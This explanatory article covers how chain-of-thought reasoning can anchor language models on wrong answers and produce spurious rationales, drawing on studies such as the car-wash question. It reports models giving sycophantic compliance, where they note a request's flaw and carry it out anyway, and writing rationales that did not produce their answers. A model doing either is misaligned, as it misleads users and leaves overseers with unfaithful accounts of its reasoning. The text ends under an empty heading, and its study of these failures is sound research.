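# How Chain-of-Thought Prompting Can Anchor Language Models on Wrong Answers and Produce Spurious Rationales

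## How a model's written reasoning affects its answer

In chain-of-thought prompting, the user gets a large language model to write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before it answers. The technique dates from 2022, when it sharply raised accuracy on arithmetic word problems, and developers have since trained their models to reason this way without a special prompt. Writing out the reasoning can help because the answer depends partly on the text the model has already written. This dependence also creates a known weakness, because a mistaken or one-sided line of reasoning can lead to a wrong answer and leave the reader with a plausible argument for it.

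### Writing one token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describe how the transformer, the network design behind essentially all large language models, processes them. The input layer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. A fixed number of further layers then recompute these vectors. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from other positions to each vector, using a weighted sum whose weights depend on how well the vectors match. In models that generate text, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The output layer uses the vector at the last position to produce the next token. The program appends that token to the text and runs the network again.

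*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the model as a function that maps the tokens so far to a probability distribution over the next one, p(· | x₁, …, xₙ). The program picks a token xₙ₊₁ from this distribution, either the most likely one or a random draw, and appends it, so the next distribution is p(· | x₁, …, xₙ, xₙ₊₁). The model processes the user's tokens and its own in the same way. Chat products use additional tokens to mark who wrote what.

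### Answering with and without steps

In direct answering, the model gives its answer without writing any reasoning first. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares this with chain-of-thought prompting on a question about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 under direct answering. Under chain-of-thought prompting, it first wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 apples remained. With the 3 already in the text, it then wrote that 3 + 6 = 9 and answered 9.

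Researchers had trained models to write intermediate steps before 2022, but this required large sets of carefully written rationales. Wei and colleagues changed only the prompt, placing a few worked examples with written reasoning before the question (eight for most of the arithmetic tests). On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 17.9% to 56.9%. PaLM has 540 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters did not benefit, and the smaller ones tended to write fluent but illogical reasoning.

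Chain-of-thought prompting does not require worked examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) just added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question. This raised the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier arithmetic set, but did not improve it on common-sense questions.

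A reasoning model needs neither device, because training has made it reason at length by default. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the dominant training method, which the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 helped to establish in 2025. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of reasoning. They then apply reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The reward often depends on a final answer that a program can check. Longer chains of reasoning and self-checking emerge during this second phase.

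Users of the leading models of late 2026 adjust how much work a model does through an effort setting. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's guide to its strongest generally available model, directs users to this setting when easy requests take too long. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, Willison (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra draw a pelican on a bicycle at three effort levels. The drawing cost 11.55 cents at "high", 17.70 cents at "xhigh" and 88.71 cents at "max". At the model's price of $40 per million output tokens, the "high" and "max" drawings correspond to roughly 2,900 and 22,000 tokens, including the code of the drawing. However, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports better results on demanding tasks from fewer output tokens.

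### Two stages, and an error at either

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split the process into two stages. Let Q be the question, R the reasoning and A the answer. Then

P(A, R | Q) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R)

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the probability that the model, given the question, writes this reasoning and then this answer. The first factor on the right is the probability that it writes this particular reasoning. The second is the probability that it gives this answer once the question and the reasoning both stand in the text. The equation is the ordinary product rule of probability and assumes nothing about how the model works. The same rule divides the reasoning into its steps r₁, …, r_T:

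P(R | Q) = P(r₁ | Q) × P(r₂ | Q, r₁) × … × P(r_T | Q, r₁, …, r_T₋₁)

Each step depends on the question and on every step before it.

Kojima and colleagues' procedure makes the two stages visible by calling the model twice. The first prompt contains the question and the instruction to think step by step, and the model continues with its reasoning. The second prompt contains all of that text, including the reasoning, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completes.

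An error can enter in the reasoning or in the step from the reasoning to the answer. In the cafeteria problem, the model might write 23 − 20 = 4, carry that mistake forward to 10, and answer 10. Or it might reason correctly to 9 and still answer 27. Faulty reasoning can also end in the right answer by luck. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains in which LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, had reached correct answers on GSM8K. In two of them, the model had reached the answer by coincidence.

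To tell the two kinds of error apart, Wan and colleagues used four stronger language models to identify which answer each piece of reasoning supported, whether or not that answer was correct, and took the majority verdict. They counted a second-stage error when the model's final answer differed from this verdict. In their main test, with the small model Mistral-7B on common-sense questions, both kinds occurred. First-stage errors became the larger share on questions where the model, when answering directly, had put high probability on a wrong option.

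### Why written steps help

A transformer runs its layers one after another, but each layer processes all positions at once. One pass can therefore do a lot of work in parallel, but the fixed number of layers limits how many operations it can do in sequence, each using the result of the last. A longer question doesn't raise this limit, because it adds positions but no layers. Li and colleagues argue that written steps do raise it, and that with T steps the number of serial operations can grow to T. When the program writes an intermediate result back into the text, the first layer of the next pass can use it, which leaves the full stack of layers for further work. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) compares each written token to a recurrent state, a memory that one step of a computation passes to the next.

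Li and colleagues' proof shows in detail how this can work. They take a Boolean circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates, and have the transformer write the output of one gate per step. Attention looks up the values of the two gates that feed the current one, the rest of the layer computes the new value, and the model writes it down for later gates to look up. A fixed-depth transformer can therefore reproduce any circuit of T gates in T steps, provided T grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length.

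They also trained small transformers from scratch on a task that should require serial computation. The model is given a sequence of permutations, each a reordering of five items, and must give the result of applying them in order. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five items. Only the models that wrote out the result after each permutation solved the task well. To test whether the written steps helped merely by giving the models more to learn from in training, the experimenters trained other models to predict the same intermediate results without ever receiving them as input. These models did worse, which suggests that the gain came from feeding the written steps back into the model.

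Kolaitis and Sengupta set out what theorists have proved in general. If numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, a transformer that answers directly can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are those that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve. Writing a logarithmic number of steps does not let it solve problems outside that class. With polynomially many steps, transformers with an idealised form of attention solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Most theorists believe this second class is larger, but nobody has proved it, so the advantage of written steps at this level of precision depends on a conjecture. Li and colleagues prove the advantage unconditionally at constant precision.

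These theorems concern what a network could compute, under some setting of its parameters, as inputs grow longer. They do not by themselves explain why a very large model failed to subtract 20 from 23 and add 6, since it has more than enough layers for that calculation. The more likely explanation is that training had not produced a reliable way to do both operations in one pass, although each was easy alone.

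Experiments that varied the prompt support the view that the content of the reasoning steps matters. Wei and colleagues had LaMDA and PaLM replace their reasoning with a row of dots, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. Accuracy stayed at about the level of direct answering. The dots gave the models extra forward passes but no intermediate results to use. Accuracy was also no better than direct answering when the models wrote their reasoning after the answer, too late to influence it.

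Reasoning models appear to gain in the same way. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that these models use about as many of their layers as the models they started from, so the improvement comes from longer text rather than deeper computation per token. Extra steps can also be carried out without readable text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) covers designs that repeatedly pass intermediate results through the network as vectors.

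### Why a wrong step carries forward

A written result is useful because later steps can build on it, but they can build on a wrong result just as easily. Once the text of the cafeteria problem contains "23 − 20 = 4", the natural continuation is 4 + 6 = 10, which is correct addition but gives the wrong answer.

The text also records which token the program picked, but not how close the choice was. If the model gives 3 a probability of 55% and 4 a probability of 40%, and the program samples the 4, the text is the same as if the model had given 4 a probability of 99%. Later positions can still use the vectors computed earlier, so the network may retain some information about how close the choice was.

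This dependence is complete in the permutation task. Because every permutation can be undone, applying the same reorderings to two different intermediate results always gives two different final orders. One wrong intermediate result followed by only correct steps therefore always leads to a wrong final order. The model can correct the error only by going back to the earlier permutations. Li and colleagues' experiment does not show whether their models could do this, because they supplied the correct intermediate results at every step in both training and testing.

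In ordinary use, the question stays in the text and the model can still attend to it, so it can detect an error and write a correction. But if a problem is long enough to need written steps, a single forward pass may be too shallow to recheck the whole chain, and the model would have to write out the check too. Wei and colleagues also read 50 of LaMDA's chains that ended in wrong answers on GSM8K. In 46% of them, the reasoning was almost right, and the answer was spoiled by a small error such as a miscalculation, a misplaced symbol or one missing step. The other 54% had serious errors of understanding or coherence.

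### What the model favours before it writes

A wrong step in a model's reasoning may result from its prior belief, meaning the probabilities it gives to the possible answers before it writes any reasoning. This belief can affect both which reasoning the model writes and how it uses that reasoning to answer. Wan and colleagues illustrate this with a common-sense question about playing the guitar, where a prior belief in "making music" leads the model to favour facts that fit that answer over other relevant ones. Nobody can observe prior belief directly, so they estimate it by having the model answer without written reasoning. For each option in a multiple-choice question, they average the log-probabilities of its tokens, then convert these averages into probabilities that sum to one.

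Other researchers study the network's activations, the vectors that its layers compute at each position in the text. They often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property, such as the model's upcoming answer, from the activations alone. Hu and colleagues describe studies in which linear probes, the simplest kind, could predict from the activations of particular layers whether a model's answer was correct. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the output changes.

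## What counts as anchoring and what counts as a spurious rationale

Anchoring occurs when an early or supplied answer, number or step influences everything written after it more than its value as evidence justifies. A spurious rationale is reasoning that appears to support an answer but either did not produce it or does not support it. The two often occur together, because a model that keeps to an answer for poor reasons can still write plausible ones. They can also occur separately and need different tests.

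### The terms in psychology and in language models

In psychology, anchoring means that an arbitrary initial value shifts a person's later estimate towards it. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) traces the idea to Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 work. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and interpret information in ways that support what one already believes. Wan and colleagues take this definition from Nickerson (1998). Unlike confirmation bias, anchoring doesn't require a prior belief, since an anchor can come from anywhere, including a random number.

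Owusu and colleagues' experiment shows what anchoring means when the subject is a model. They put a sentence about a slot machine, containing an irrelevant number, before a multiple-choice question with numerical answers. The control prompt is identical except that a string of Xs replaces the number. For each prompt they compute

m = logit(correct option) − logit(anchor option)

where a logit is the raw score that the model gives an option before converting scores into probabilities. The effect of the anchor is Δm, the value of m with the number minus its value with the Xs. If m falls from 3 to 1, for instance, the odds of the correct option over the anchor option fall from about 20 to 1 to about 2.7 to 1. The slot-machine number carries no information about the question, so any consistent shift towards it counts as anchoring. The models in this experiment answered with a single letter, which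 shows that anchoring does not require a chain of thought.

A model's own earlier steps are harder to judge because they usually are evidence. A model that subtracts correctly 95% of the time should rely heavily on its subtractions in later steps. This reliance becomes anchoring when the model relies on a step more than the step's reliability justifies, for example when it keeps a result that a check in the same text has just contradicted. Measuring anchoring therefore requires some standard for how much the answer should have changed.

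Using these terms for models assumes only a pattern of behaviour, in which answers shift towards an anchor or reasoning favours the answer the model already rated highest. It does not assume that the model wants to be right or dislikes being wrong. The "belief" that Wan and colleagues measure is a set of probabilities when the model answers directly. Part of the human definition also doesn't apply to a model without search tools, because it can't look for new information and can only write down some of the facts it has learned and leave out others. Similar behaviour could have different causes in people and in models, so a remedy that works on people might not work on models.

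### Support and production

The definition of a spurious rationale has two conditions, one about support and one about production. Reasoning supports an answer when its steps, if true, would give a reason to accept that answer, which a reader can check from the text. Only an experiment can settle whether the reasoning produced the answer, meaning that the answer would have been different if the model had written different reasoning.

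In the cafeteria problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. If a model reasons correctly to 9 but answers 27, its rationale doesn't support its answer. If it answers 9 but would have done so whatever it had written, the rationale supports the answer but didn't produce it. This rationale is spurious even though every line is true, and it will mislead a reader who takes it as a record of how the model reached the answer.

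A rationale can be wrong without being spurious. If the model miscalculates 23 − 20 as 4 and therefore answers 10, its reasoning is mistaken, but the answer still follows from the steps and the model used them to reach it.

### Four sources of anchoring

In February 2026 a question spread on social media after four chat assistants got it wrong. In a common version, a user who wants to wash their car asks, "The car wash is 100 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The question can illustrate every source of anchoring.

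One source of anchoring is the model's prior belief. Walking is the sensible choice for most trips of 100 metres, so a model may favour "walk" before it has written anything.

Another possible anchor is the model's own early steps. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether to walk or drive to a car wash and had it answer under the headings Situation, Task, Action and Result, the STAR format used in job interviews. The model recommended driving in 17 of 20 runs, and in all 17 the line under "Task" was mainly about getting the car to the car wash. In the 3 runs that recommended walking, that line was about the person. This fits the idea that an early step influences the rest, although a run already leaning towards "drive" might also have been more likely to mention the car in that line.

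Material planted in the prompt can also act as an anchor. Owusu and colleagues' slot-machine number is one example, and in the car-wash case, a remark that a neighbour always walks there would be another.

The last source is an answer stated within the reasoning. Wan and colleagues observed that an explicit conclusion in the middle of a chain strongly influences the later steps and the final answer. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports that, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the STAR instruction led to the right answer in 100 of 100 runs when it was in a ten-line prompt. In a commercial interview-coaching product's prompt of more than 60 lines, it did so in none of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. Jo attributes the drop to instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to give its conclusion first. In a separate manual test,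 the model opened with "Short answer: Walk.", then reasoned that the car had to be there, and ended by advising the user to drive.

That transcript is weaker evidence of anchoring than Jo suggests, because the later reasoning moved away from the opening answer. The opening answer harmed a user who read only the first line. The counted runs also do not isolate the effect of the order of answer and reasoning, since the long prompt set a persona, a word limit and many other rules.

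### Failures that resemble anchoring

Overthinking is close to the opposite of anchoring, in which a model revises too little. An overthinking model reaches an adequate answer and keeps reasoning, which wastes tokens and sometimes leads it to abandon that answer. In the cafeteria problem, it might reach 9, then reason that the 20 apples may not have been eaten and change its answer to 29.

Sycophancy means agreeing with users, or doing what they ask, at the expense of accuracy. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that cannot work as stated, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers that invite a calculation. They label a response "sycophantic compliance" when it points out the problem and then carries out the request anyway. GLM-5.1 did this on 44.0% of the requests and Claude Opus 4.6 on 13.2%. These rates do not estimate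 how often it happens in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues selected requests that made models fail. The label also doesn't establish the cause, since the numbers may have prompted the calculation without any deference to the user. Researchers could separate anchoring from sycophancy more cleanly by presenting the same wrong suggestion once as stray text and once as the user's opinion. The effect of the stray text is anchoring, and any additional effect of the user's opinion is sycophancy.

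Anchoring moves a model's answers towards an identifiable value, and if an experimenter changes that value, the answers should shift too. Ordinary calculation errors, such as writing 23 − 20 = 4 when nothing in the text favours 4, should instead scatter over many runs or follow the model's usual weaknesses in arithmetic.

A model may also lack the knowledge it needs. If its training data never mentioned the birth year of a minor painter, it will guess, and it will guess just as badly when someone asks for the year in isolation. Wu and colleagues took the cases of sycophantic compliance from four models and asked about the relevant fact without the surrounding task. Each model then correctly identified the impossibility in more than 90% of its cases. The original responses in these cases had already pointed out the problem, so the result does not show that the models had the knowledge in the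 many cases where they never mentioned it. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that models averaged 40% on brainteasers with hidden physical constraints, and it likewise attributes the errors to knowledge that the models have but fail to apply.

Lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the wrong answers to the car-wash question. Without a system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking in all 20 runs. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, the model corrected itself in 19 of them. The follow-up was a leading question, but it contained no new facts.

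### Comparing the same questions with and without reasoning

A researcher can check whether the chain of thought causes an error by giving the model the same questions with and without a chain of thought, then comparing the answers question by question. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, the model gets 700 right when it answers directly. With a chain of thought, it corrects 65 of the wrong answers but changes 55 of the right answers to wrong ones.

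| | Right with chain of thought | Wrong with chain of thought | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right directly | 645 | 55 | 700 |
| Wrong directly | 65 | 235 | 300 |
| Total | 710 | 290 | 1,000 |

Reasoning changed the correctness of 120 answers, even though accuracy rose only from 70.0% to 71.0%. Wu and colleagues state that when any two prompts are compared on the same items, the change in accuracy equals the share of items repaired minus the share broken. Here that is 6.5% − 5.5% = 1.0 percentage point, the same gain that ten repairs and no breakages would have given.

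The chain of thought may have caused the errors in the 55 broken answers, which amount to 5.5% of all questions and 7.9% of those the model got right directly. The model also got the other 235 questions wrong when it answered directly, so the reasoning did not cause those errors, although it failed to correct them. Recording whether the wrong answer stayed the same helps to interpret these cases. If it did, the chain may have been a justification for an answer the model already favoured, or the model may have lacked the knowledge to answer correctly. If it changed, the reasoning affected the answer without improving it.

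The comparison shows where errors occur but not what causes them. A broken answer could come from anchoring on an early step, from a slip or from overthinking. To show anchoring, the researcher has to change only the suspected anchor and see whether the answer changes with it.

Programs usually pick tokens partly at random, so some answers would also change between two runs of direct answering. Suppose that in the invented test the model, answering directly, always gets 620 questions right, always gets 220 wrong, and gets the remaining 160 right half the time. One run then yields 700 right answers on average. A second direct run would turn about 40 right answers wrong (160 × ½ × ½) and about 40 wrong answers right. Compared with this baseline, the chain of thought turned 15 more right answers wrong and 25 more wrong answers right.

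Even these differences are only net figures. If the model answered all 160 uncertain questions correctly with reasoning, all 55 breakages would come from questions it had reliably got right, and none from chance. Running each question many times with and without reasoning would separate damage from chance. A question that the model gets right in 19 of 20 direct runs but only 4 of 20 runs with reasoning is a clear case of damage.

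The car-wash question shows that a single run can be misleading. In Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, published by an AI company in February 2026, the model GLM-4.7 got the question wrong when asked once and right in 6 of 10 repeats. GPT-5 was right in 7 of 10. Opper also had 10,000 people answer the question, and 71.5% chose "drive".

### Did reasoning cause the car-wash error?

The most detailed study of one model is *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026). In July 2026, Jo put the question to Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model with a thinking mode that users can switch on or off. Across 210 runs with five different system prompts, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and made no clear recommendation in the other 6. Jo's rates imply that it recommended walking in 100 of 105 runs with thinking off and 94 of 105 with thinking on. Nine of the ten "drive"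 answers came with thinking on, so thinking occasionally corrected the error. Telling the model that the car was parked in the user's driveway made little difference.

Jo's first set of runs showed a larger apparent benefit, but most of it disappeared when Jo raised the token limit from 1,024 to 4,096. Under the lower limit, the share of "walk" answers in thinking mode fell as low as 45% with some prompts. In 31 of the 35 thinking-mode runs without a recommendation, that limit had cut the model off before it could answer.

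A model with thinking off can still write an explanation before its recommendation, and the STAR prompt required one, so these runs are not a strict comparison with direct answering. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) left no room for reasoning by placing the word "Final:" straight after the question and comparing the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word. Six of seven open-weight models, including Qwen3-8B, gave "walk" the higher probability under all six wordings of the question. The average odds of "walk" over "drive" ranged from about 9 to 1 to nearly a million to 1.

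They then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the results with those for a trip to a coffee shop, where no car is needed. In every model, the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both trips, and the need to bring the car lowered it by a roughly constant amount. In the six failing models, that reduction was too small to outweigh a short distance, so they switched to "drive" only at a distance between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

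Together, the two studies make it unlikely that reasoning caused Qwen3-8B's error. The model already favoured "walk" without reasoning, and its reasoning rarely overturned this. Most of its errors belong with the 235 in the table that persisted. The anchoring comes from the prior belief, which the short distance in the question evokes.

The rationales do not support their answers. In one run that Jo describes, Qwen3-8B's reasoning covered walking speed, weather and effort, and mentioned once where the car might be parked without settling it. In the earlier study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 70% of the failed answers cited the short distance, and about 20% added reasons such as saving fuel. Those points may be true, but they are not reasons to leave the car at home when the aim is to wash it. About 10% noted that the car had to be there but still recommended walking.

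Reasoning can also correct the same error. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, adding the STAR instruction to a short role description raised the share of right answers from 0% to 85%, while Qwen3-8B chose "walk" in every run with the same prompt. Jo also suggests that a wrong answer is harder to correct once a structured argument supports it, but the evidence is that only two of the three failures under STAR (67%) recovered after the follow-up question, which is too few runs to support the idea.

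### Evidence from inside the model

A pre-committed answer is one already fixed inside the model before it writes its reasoning. Jo looked for one in Qwen3-8B with an activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations. Jo gave the oracle activations from just before the recommendation in 22 runs and asked, "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" The oracle answered "walk" for 15 of the 22 (68%), compared with 4 of 23 (17%) for activations from unrelated texts, such as recipes and computer code.

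This evidence is preliminary, as Jo stresses. It comes from one model, one question and one layer of the network. The oracle was also sensitive to wording. In a check on 16 runs where the activations included the word "walk", the oracle gave the right answer 11 times when asked to choose between walking and driving, but only twice when asked openly what answer the model would give.

Two results also cast doubt on whether the oracle was detecting a commitment. In the 16 runs that ended in "walk", the oracle answered "walk" for 6 at the start of the response and for 10 just before the recommendation. That difference could easily be chance, so the data cannot show whether the answer was fixed at the outset or formed during the reasoning. In five of the six runs that ended in "drive", the oracle answered "walk" immediately before the model recommended driving. Jo reads this as a default that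 late reasoning can override, but the oracle could equally be picking up the general association between short trips and walking, whatever the model is about to recommend.

### Newer models

Many newer models get the original question right. In comparisons that Opper published, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.5 all chose "drive". Claude Fable 5 called it a "classic trick question", so the question's fame may have helped. In another Opper comparison, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B still chose "walk", with fluent arguments about fuel and convenience. GPT-OSS-120B was the only model that preferred "drive" in Li, Zhang and colleagues' test without reasoning. Reasoning may therefore have changed its right answer to a wrong one, but a single response to a differently worded question cannot establish that.

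A right answer can also come from a habit of choosing the cautious option. To detect this, Li, Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 less familiar scenarios, each in two versions that differ by a small edit. In one version a hidden requirement applies, as with the car that needs washing. In the other it doesn't, as when someone goes to the car wash only to buy a gift card. They score a model by its selectivity,

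S = p_A − p_R

where p_A is the probability of choosing the cautious option when the requirement applies and p_R the probability of choosing it when the requirement is absent. A model that always answers "drive" scores zero. Among ten models that they tested in July 2026, S ranged from 0.41 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.88 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. All ten sometimes chose the cautious option needlessly, in 12% to 39% of trials.

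Scenarios like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination, remained the hardest. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average. Li, Zhang and colleagues tried adding an instruction to think step by step for four models, and it changed selectivity by no more than 0.013 in any of them. However, the models ran at their default reasoning settings, so some may have been reasoning before they answered even without the instruction.

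## Answers settled before the reasoning is written

If a model already favours an answer when it starts to reason, its chain of thought may justify that answer. The model can then keep a wrong answer and produce arguments for it. Researchers have looked for this pattern by comparing answers given with and without reasoning, and by reading and altering the model's activations when the reasoning begins.

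### The argument and its premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. Before the model writes anything, its prior belief favours one answer.
2. This belief makes the model more likely to write considerations that support that answer, and less likely to write considerations against it.
3. The final answer depends partly on the text, which now favours the answer the model started with.

When the prior belief is wrong, the model therefore tends to keep its wrong answer and to justify it.

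Wan and colleagues express the idea by adding the prior belief, B, to the product rule for question, reasoning and answer:

P(A, R | Q, B) = P(R | Q, B) × P(A | Q, R, B)

B appears in both factors, so it can also affect the answer directly. If this direct effect is strong, the model may write good reasoning and then give an answer it doesn't support. The argument above depends only on B's effect on the reasoning.

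A hypothetical example shows how reasoning could raise a model's confidence without adding information. Suppose a model that answers directly gives 80% probability to a wrong answer and 20% to the right one. With a chain of thought, it argues for the wrong answer in 80% of runs and the right one in 20%, and always gives the answer it argued for. It is still wrong 80% of the time, but by the end of each run it gives nearly all the probability to the answer its reasoning supports. Reasoning improves accuracy only if it supports the right answer more often than the model would have chosen that answer directly.

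A model's early belief in an answer can affect its reasoning more on some questions than on others. In the cafeteria problem, a belief in the answer 27 is unlikely to change the line 23 − 20 = 3, because training has made 3 far more probable than any other continuation. A common-sense question leaves the model more choice about which facts to mention.

### Strong beliefs and one-sided reasoning

Wan and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B) on six sets of multiple-choice questions. CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA and PIQA cover everyday knowledge, social situations and physical common sense. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require the model to recall and combine facts, and a fifth set is a variant of StrategyQA that supplies those facts. AQuA has algebra word problems.

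They measure the strength of the prior belief by the entropy of the model's direct-answer probabilities. For n options,

H = −(1 / log n) × Σ P(Aᵢ | Q) log P(Aᵢ | Q)

where the sum runs over the options. H lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means a strong belief. With five options, a model that gives one of them 96% and the others 1% each has an entropy of 0.14. Probabilities of 40%, 30%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 0.88, and an even split gives 1.

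Entropy does not show whether the favoured option is right. For that they use a second quantity, which they call empirical difficulty:

D = log P(most probable wrong option | Q) − log P(right option | Q)

D is about 4.6 if the wrong option has a probability of 96% and the right one has 1%, and about −4.6 if those probabilities are swapped.

When the model had a strong belief about the answer, reasoning usually didn't change whether it was right or wrong, even when it had been confidently wrong. Answers changed more often when the belief was weak. In the main test, with Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA, stronger beliefs went with shorter rationales that explained the favoured option more and gave fewer reasons against the others. These rationales were also more likely to state a conclusion explicitly and to support the answer the model had given without reasoning. Most of these trends also appeared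 with Mistral-7B on SocialIQA and OLMo2-7B on CommonsenseQA.

The correlations fit the argument but do not establish it, because nobody changed the model's belief while holding the question fixed. Easy questions produce both confident answers and short explanations, and a short explanation of an obvious answer is not a sign of bias. Confident errors may also persist because the model has learned a false fact and repeats it in both its direct answer and its reasoning, without either influencing the other. Wan and colleagues also averaged the data within groups of questions of similar entropy, which reduces noise but can make a relationship look stronger than it is for single questions.

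### Which tasks are vulnerable

Wan and colleagues rank the task sets by how much a prior belief should be able to distort the reasoning. CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA rank highest because their questions rely on unstated, partly subjective knowledge and often allow several plausible lines of thought. PIQA and StrategyQA come next. Their facts are more objective, but the model still has to select them from memory unless they are supplied. AQuA comes last because it has formal rules and a single correct answer. The table gives percentage accuracy, first with direct answering and then with a chain of thought.

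| Task set, from most to least vulnerable | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CommonsenseQA | 71.1 → 69.0 | 70.5 → 74.2 | 62.3 → 76.6 |
| SocialIQA | 65.1 → 65.3 | 56.4 → 63.1 | 54.2 → 64.3 |
| PIQA | 80.4 → 79.6 | 72.1 → 75.7 | 66.6 → 71.3 |
| StrategyQA | 59.4 → 62.9 | 64.2 → 66.8 | 57.2 → 60.7 |
| StrategyQA with facts supplied | 73.4 → 80.8 | 76.0 → 81.7 | 71.2 → 73.8 |
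| AQuA | 21.7 → 34.3 | 29.1 → 48.0 | 24.4 → 52.8 |

All three models gained most on AQuA, and Mistral-7B lost accuracy on CommonsenseQA. Wan and colleagues say Mistral-7B's gains strictly follow the ranking, but PIQA is slightly out of place, since the model lost 0.8 points there and gained 0.2 on SocialIQA. OLMo2-7B fits the ranking much worse because, excluding AQuA, its gains shrink steadily from 14.3 points on the set ranked most vulnerable to 2.6 on the set ranked least vulnerable.

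Their explanation is that Mistral-7B has much stronger beliefs than the other two models on nearly every set. This could account for OLMo2-7B's large gain on CommonsenseQA, but not for the reversed order. The effect of supplying facts is also uncertain. It raised the benefit of reasoning from 3.5 to 7.4 points for Mistral-7B and reduced it for OLMo2-7B, but StrategyQA has only 229 questions here, so four points are about nine questions. On AQuA, direct answers were not far above the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The models needed to calculate, and that alone could explain why reasoning helped.

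### Following another model's rationale

When a model writes its own reasoning, the same belief may shape both the reasoning and the answer, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Wan and colleagues therefore had one model answer from a rationale written by another, so the answering model's belief could not have influenced the rationale. They selected questions on which the rationale contradicted the answering model's direct answer and contained enough information to settle the question by itself.

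Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B were less likely to follow each other's rationales when their own beliefs were strong. Given OLMo2-7B's rationales on CommonsenseQA, Mistral-7B chose the answer supported by the rationale in 83.3% of cases when its own belief was weak and 51.0% when it was strong. On SocialIQA, the figures were 69.8% and 38.0%. When OLMo2-7B was given Mistral-7B's rationales, the figures were 77.6% and 50.0% on CommonsenseQA, and 56.5% and 41.7% on SocialIQA.

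This is the study's best evidence that a prior belief can compete with the text when the model answers. It doesn't show that this does harm, because Wan and colleagues scored whether answers agreed with the rationale, not whether they were correct, and a model that confidently rejects a bad rationale is behaving well.

They also report that when a model's belief was strong, features of its own rationales, such as explicit conclusions, were less related to its answer. This may partly reflect the measure used, the logarithm of P(A | Q, R) / P(A | Q) for the answer the rationale supports. If that answer already has a probability of 96%, the measure cannot exceed about 0.04, which leaves little variation for any feature of the text to explain.

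These findings cover only small models and multiple-choice questions, and Wan and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which may reconsider their answers several times. Later work has found persistent errors in larger and newer models. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) asked models for a direct answer and then for an answer with full reasoning. When Qwen3-8B's direct answer was wrong, it gave the same answer after reasoning 26% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, and 62% of the time on MuSR, which asks about long stories. The rates for the much larger Qwen3-Next-80B were similar, at 32% and 59%. Some of the difference between the two sets is expected, because MuSR has fewer options and a model that guessed again from scratch would repeat its answer more often.

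Extended reasoning may weaken confirmation bias in some settings. *DERELAB* (2026) tests how models revise conclusions when new information contradicts them. It reports that 17 of the 19 combinations of model and reasoning type showed significant confirmation bias, and that Qwen3-32B's thinking mode suppressed the bias.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning

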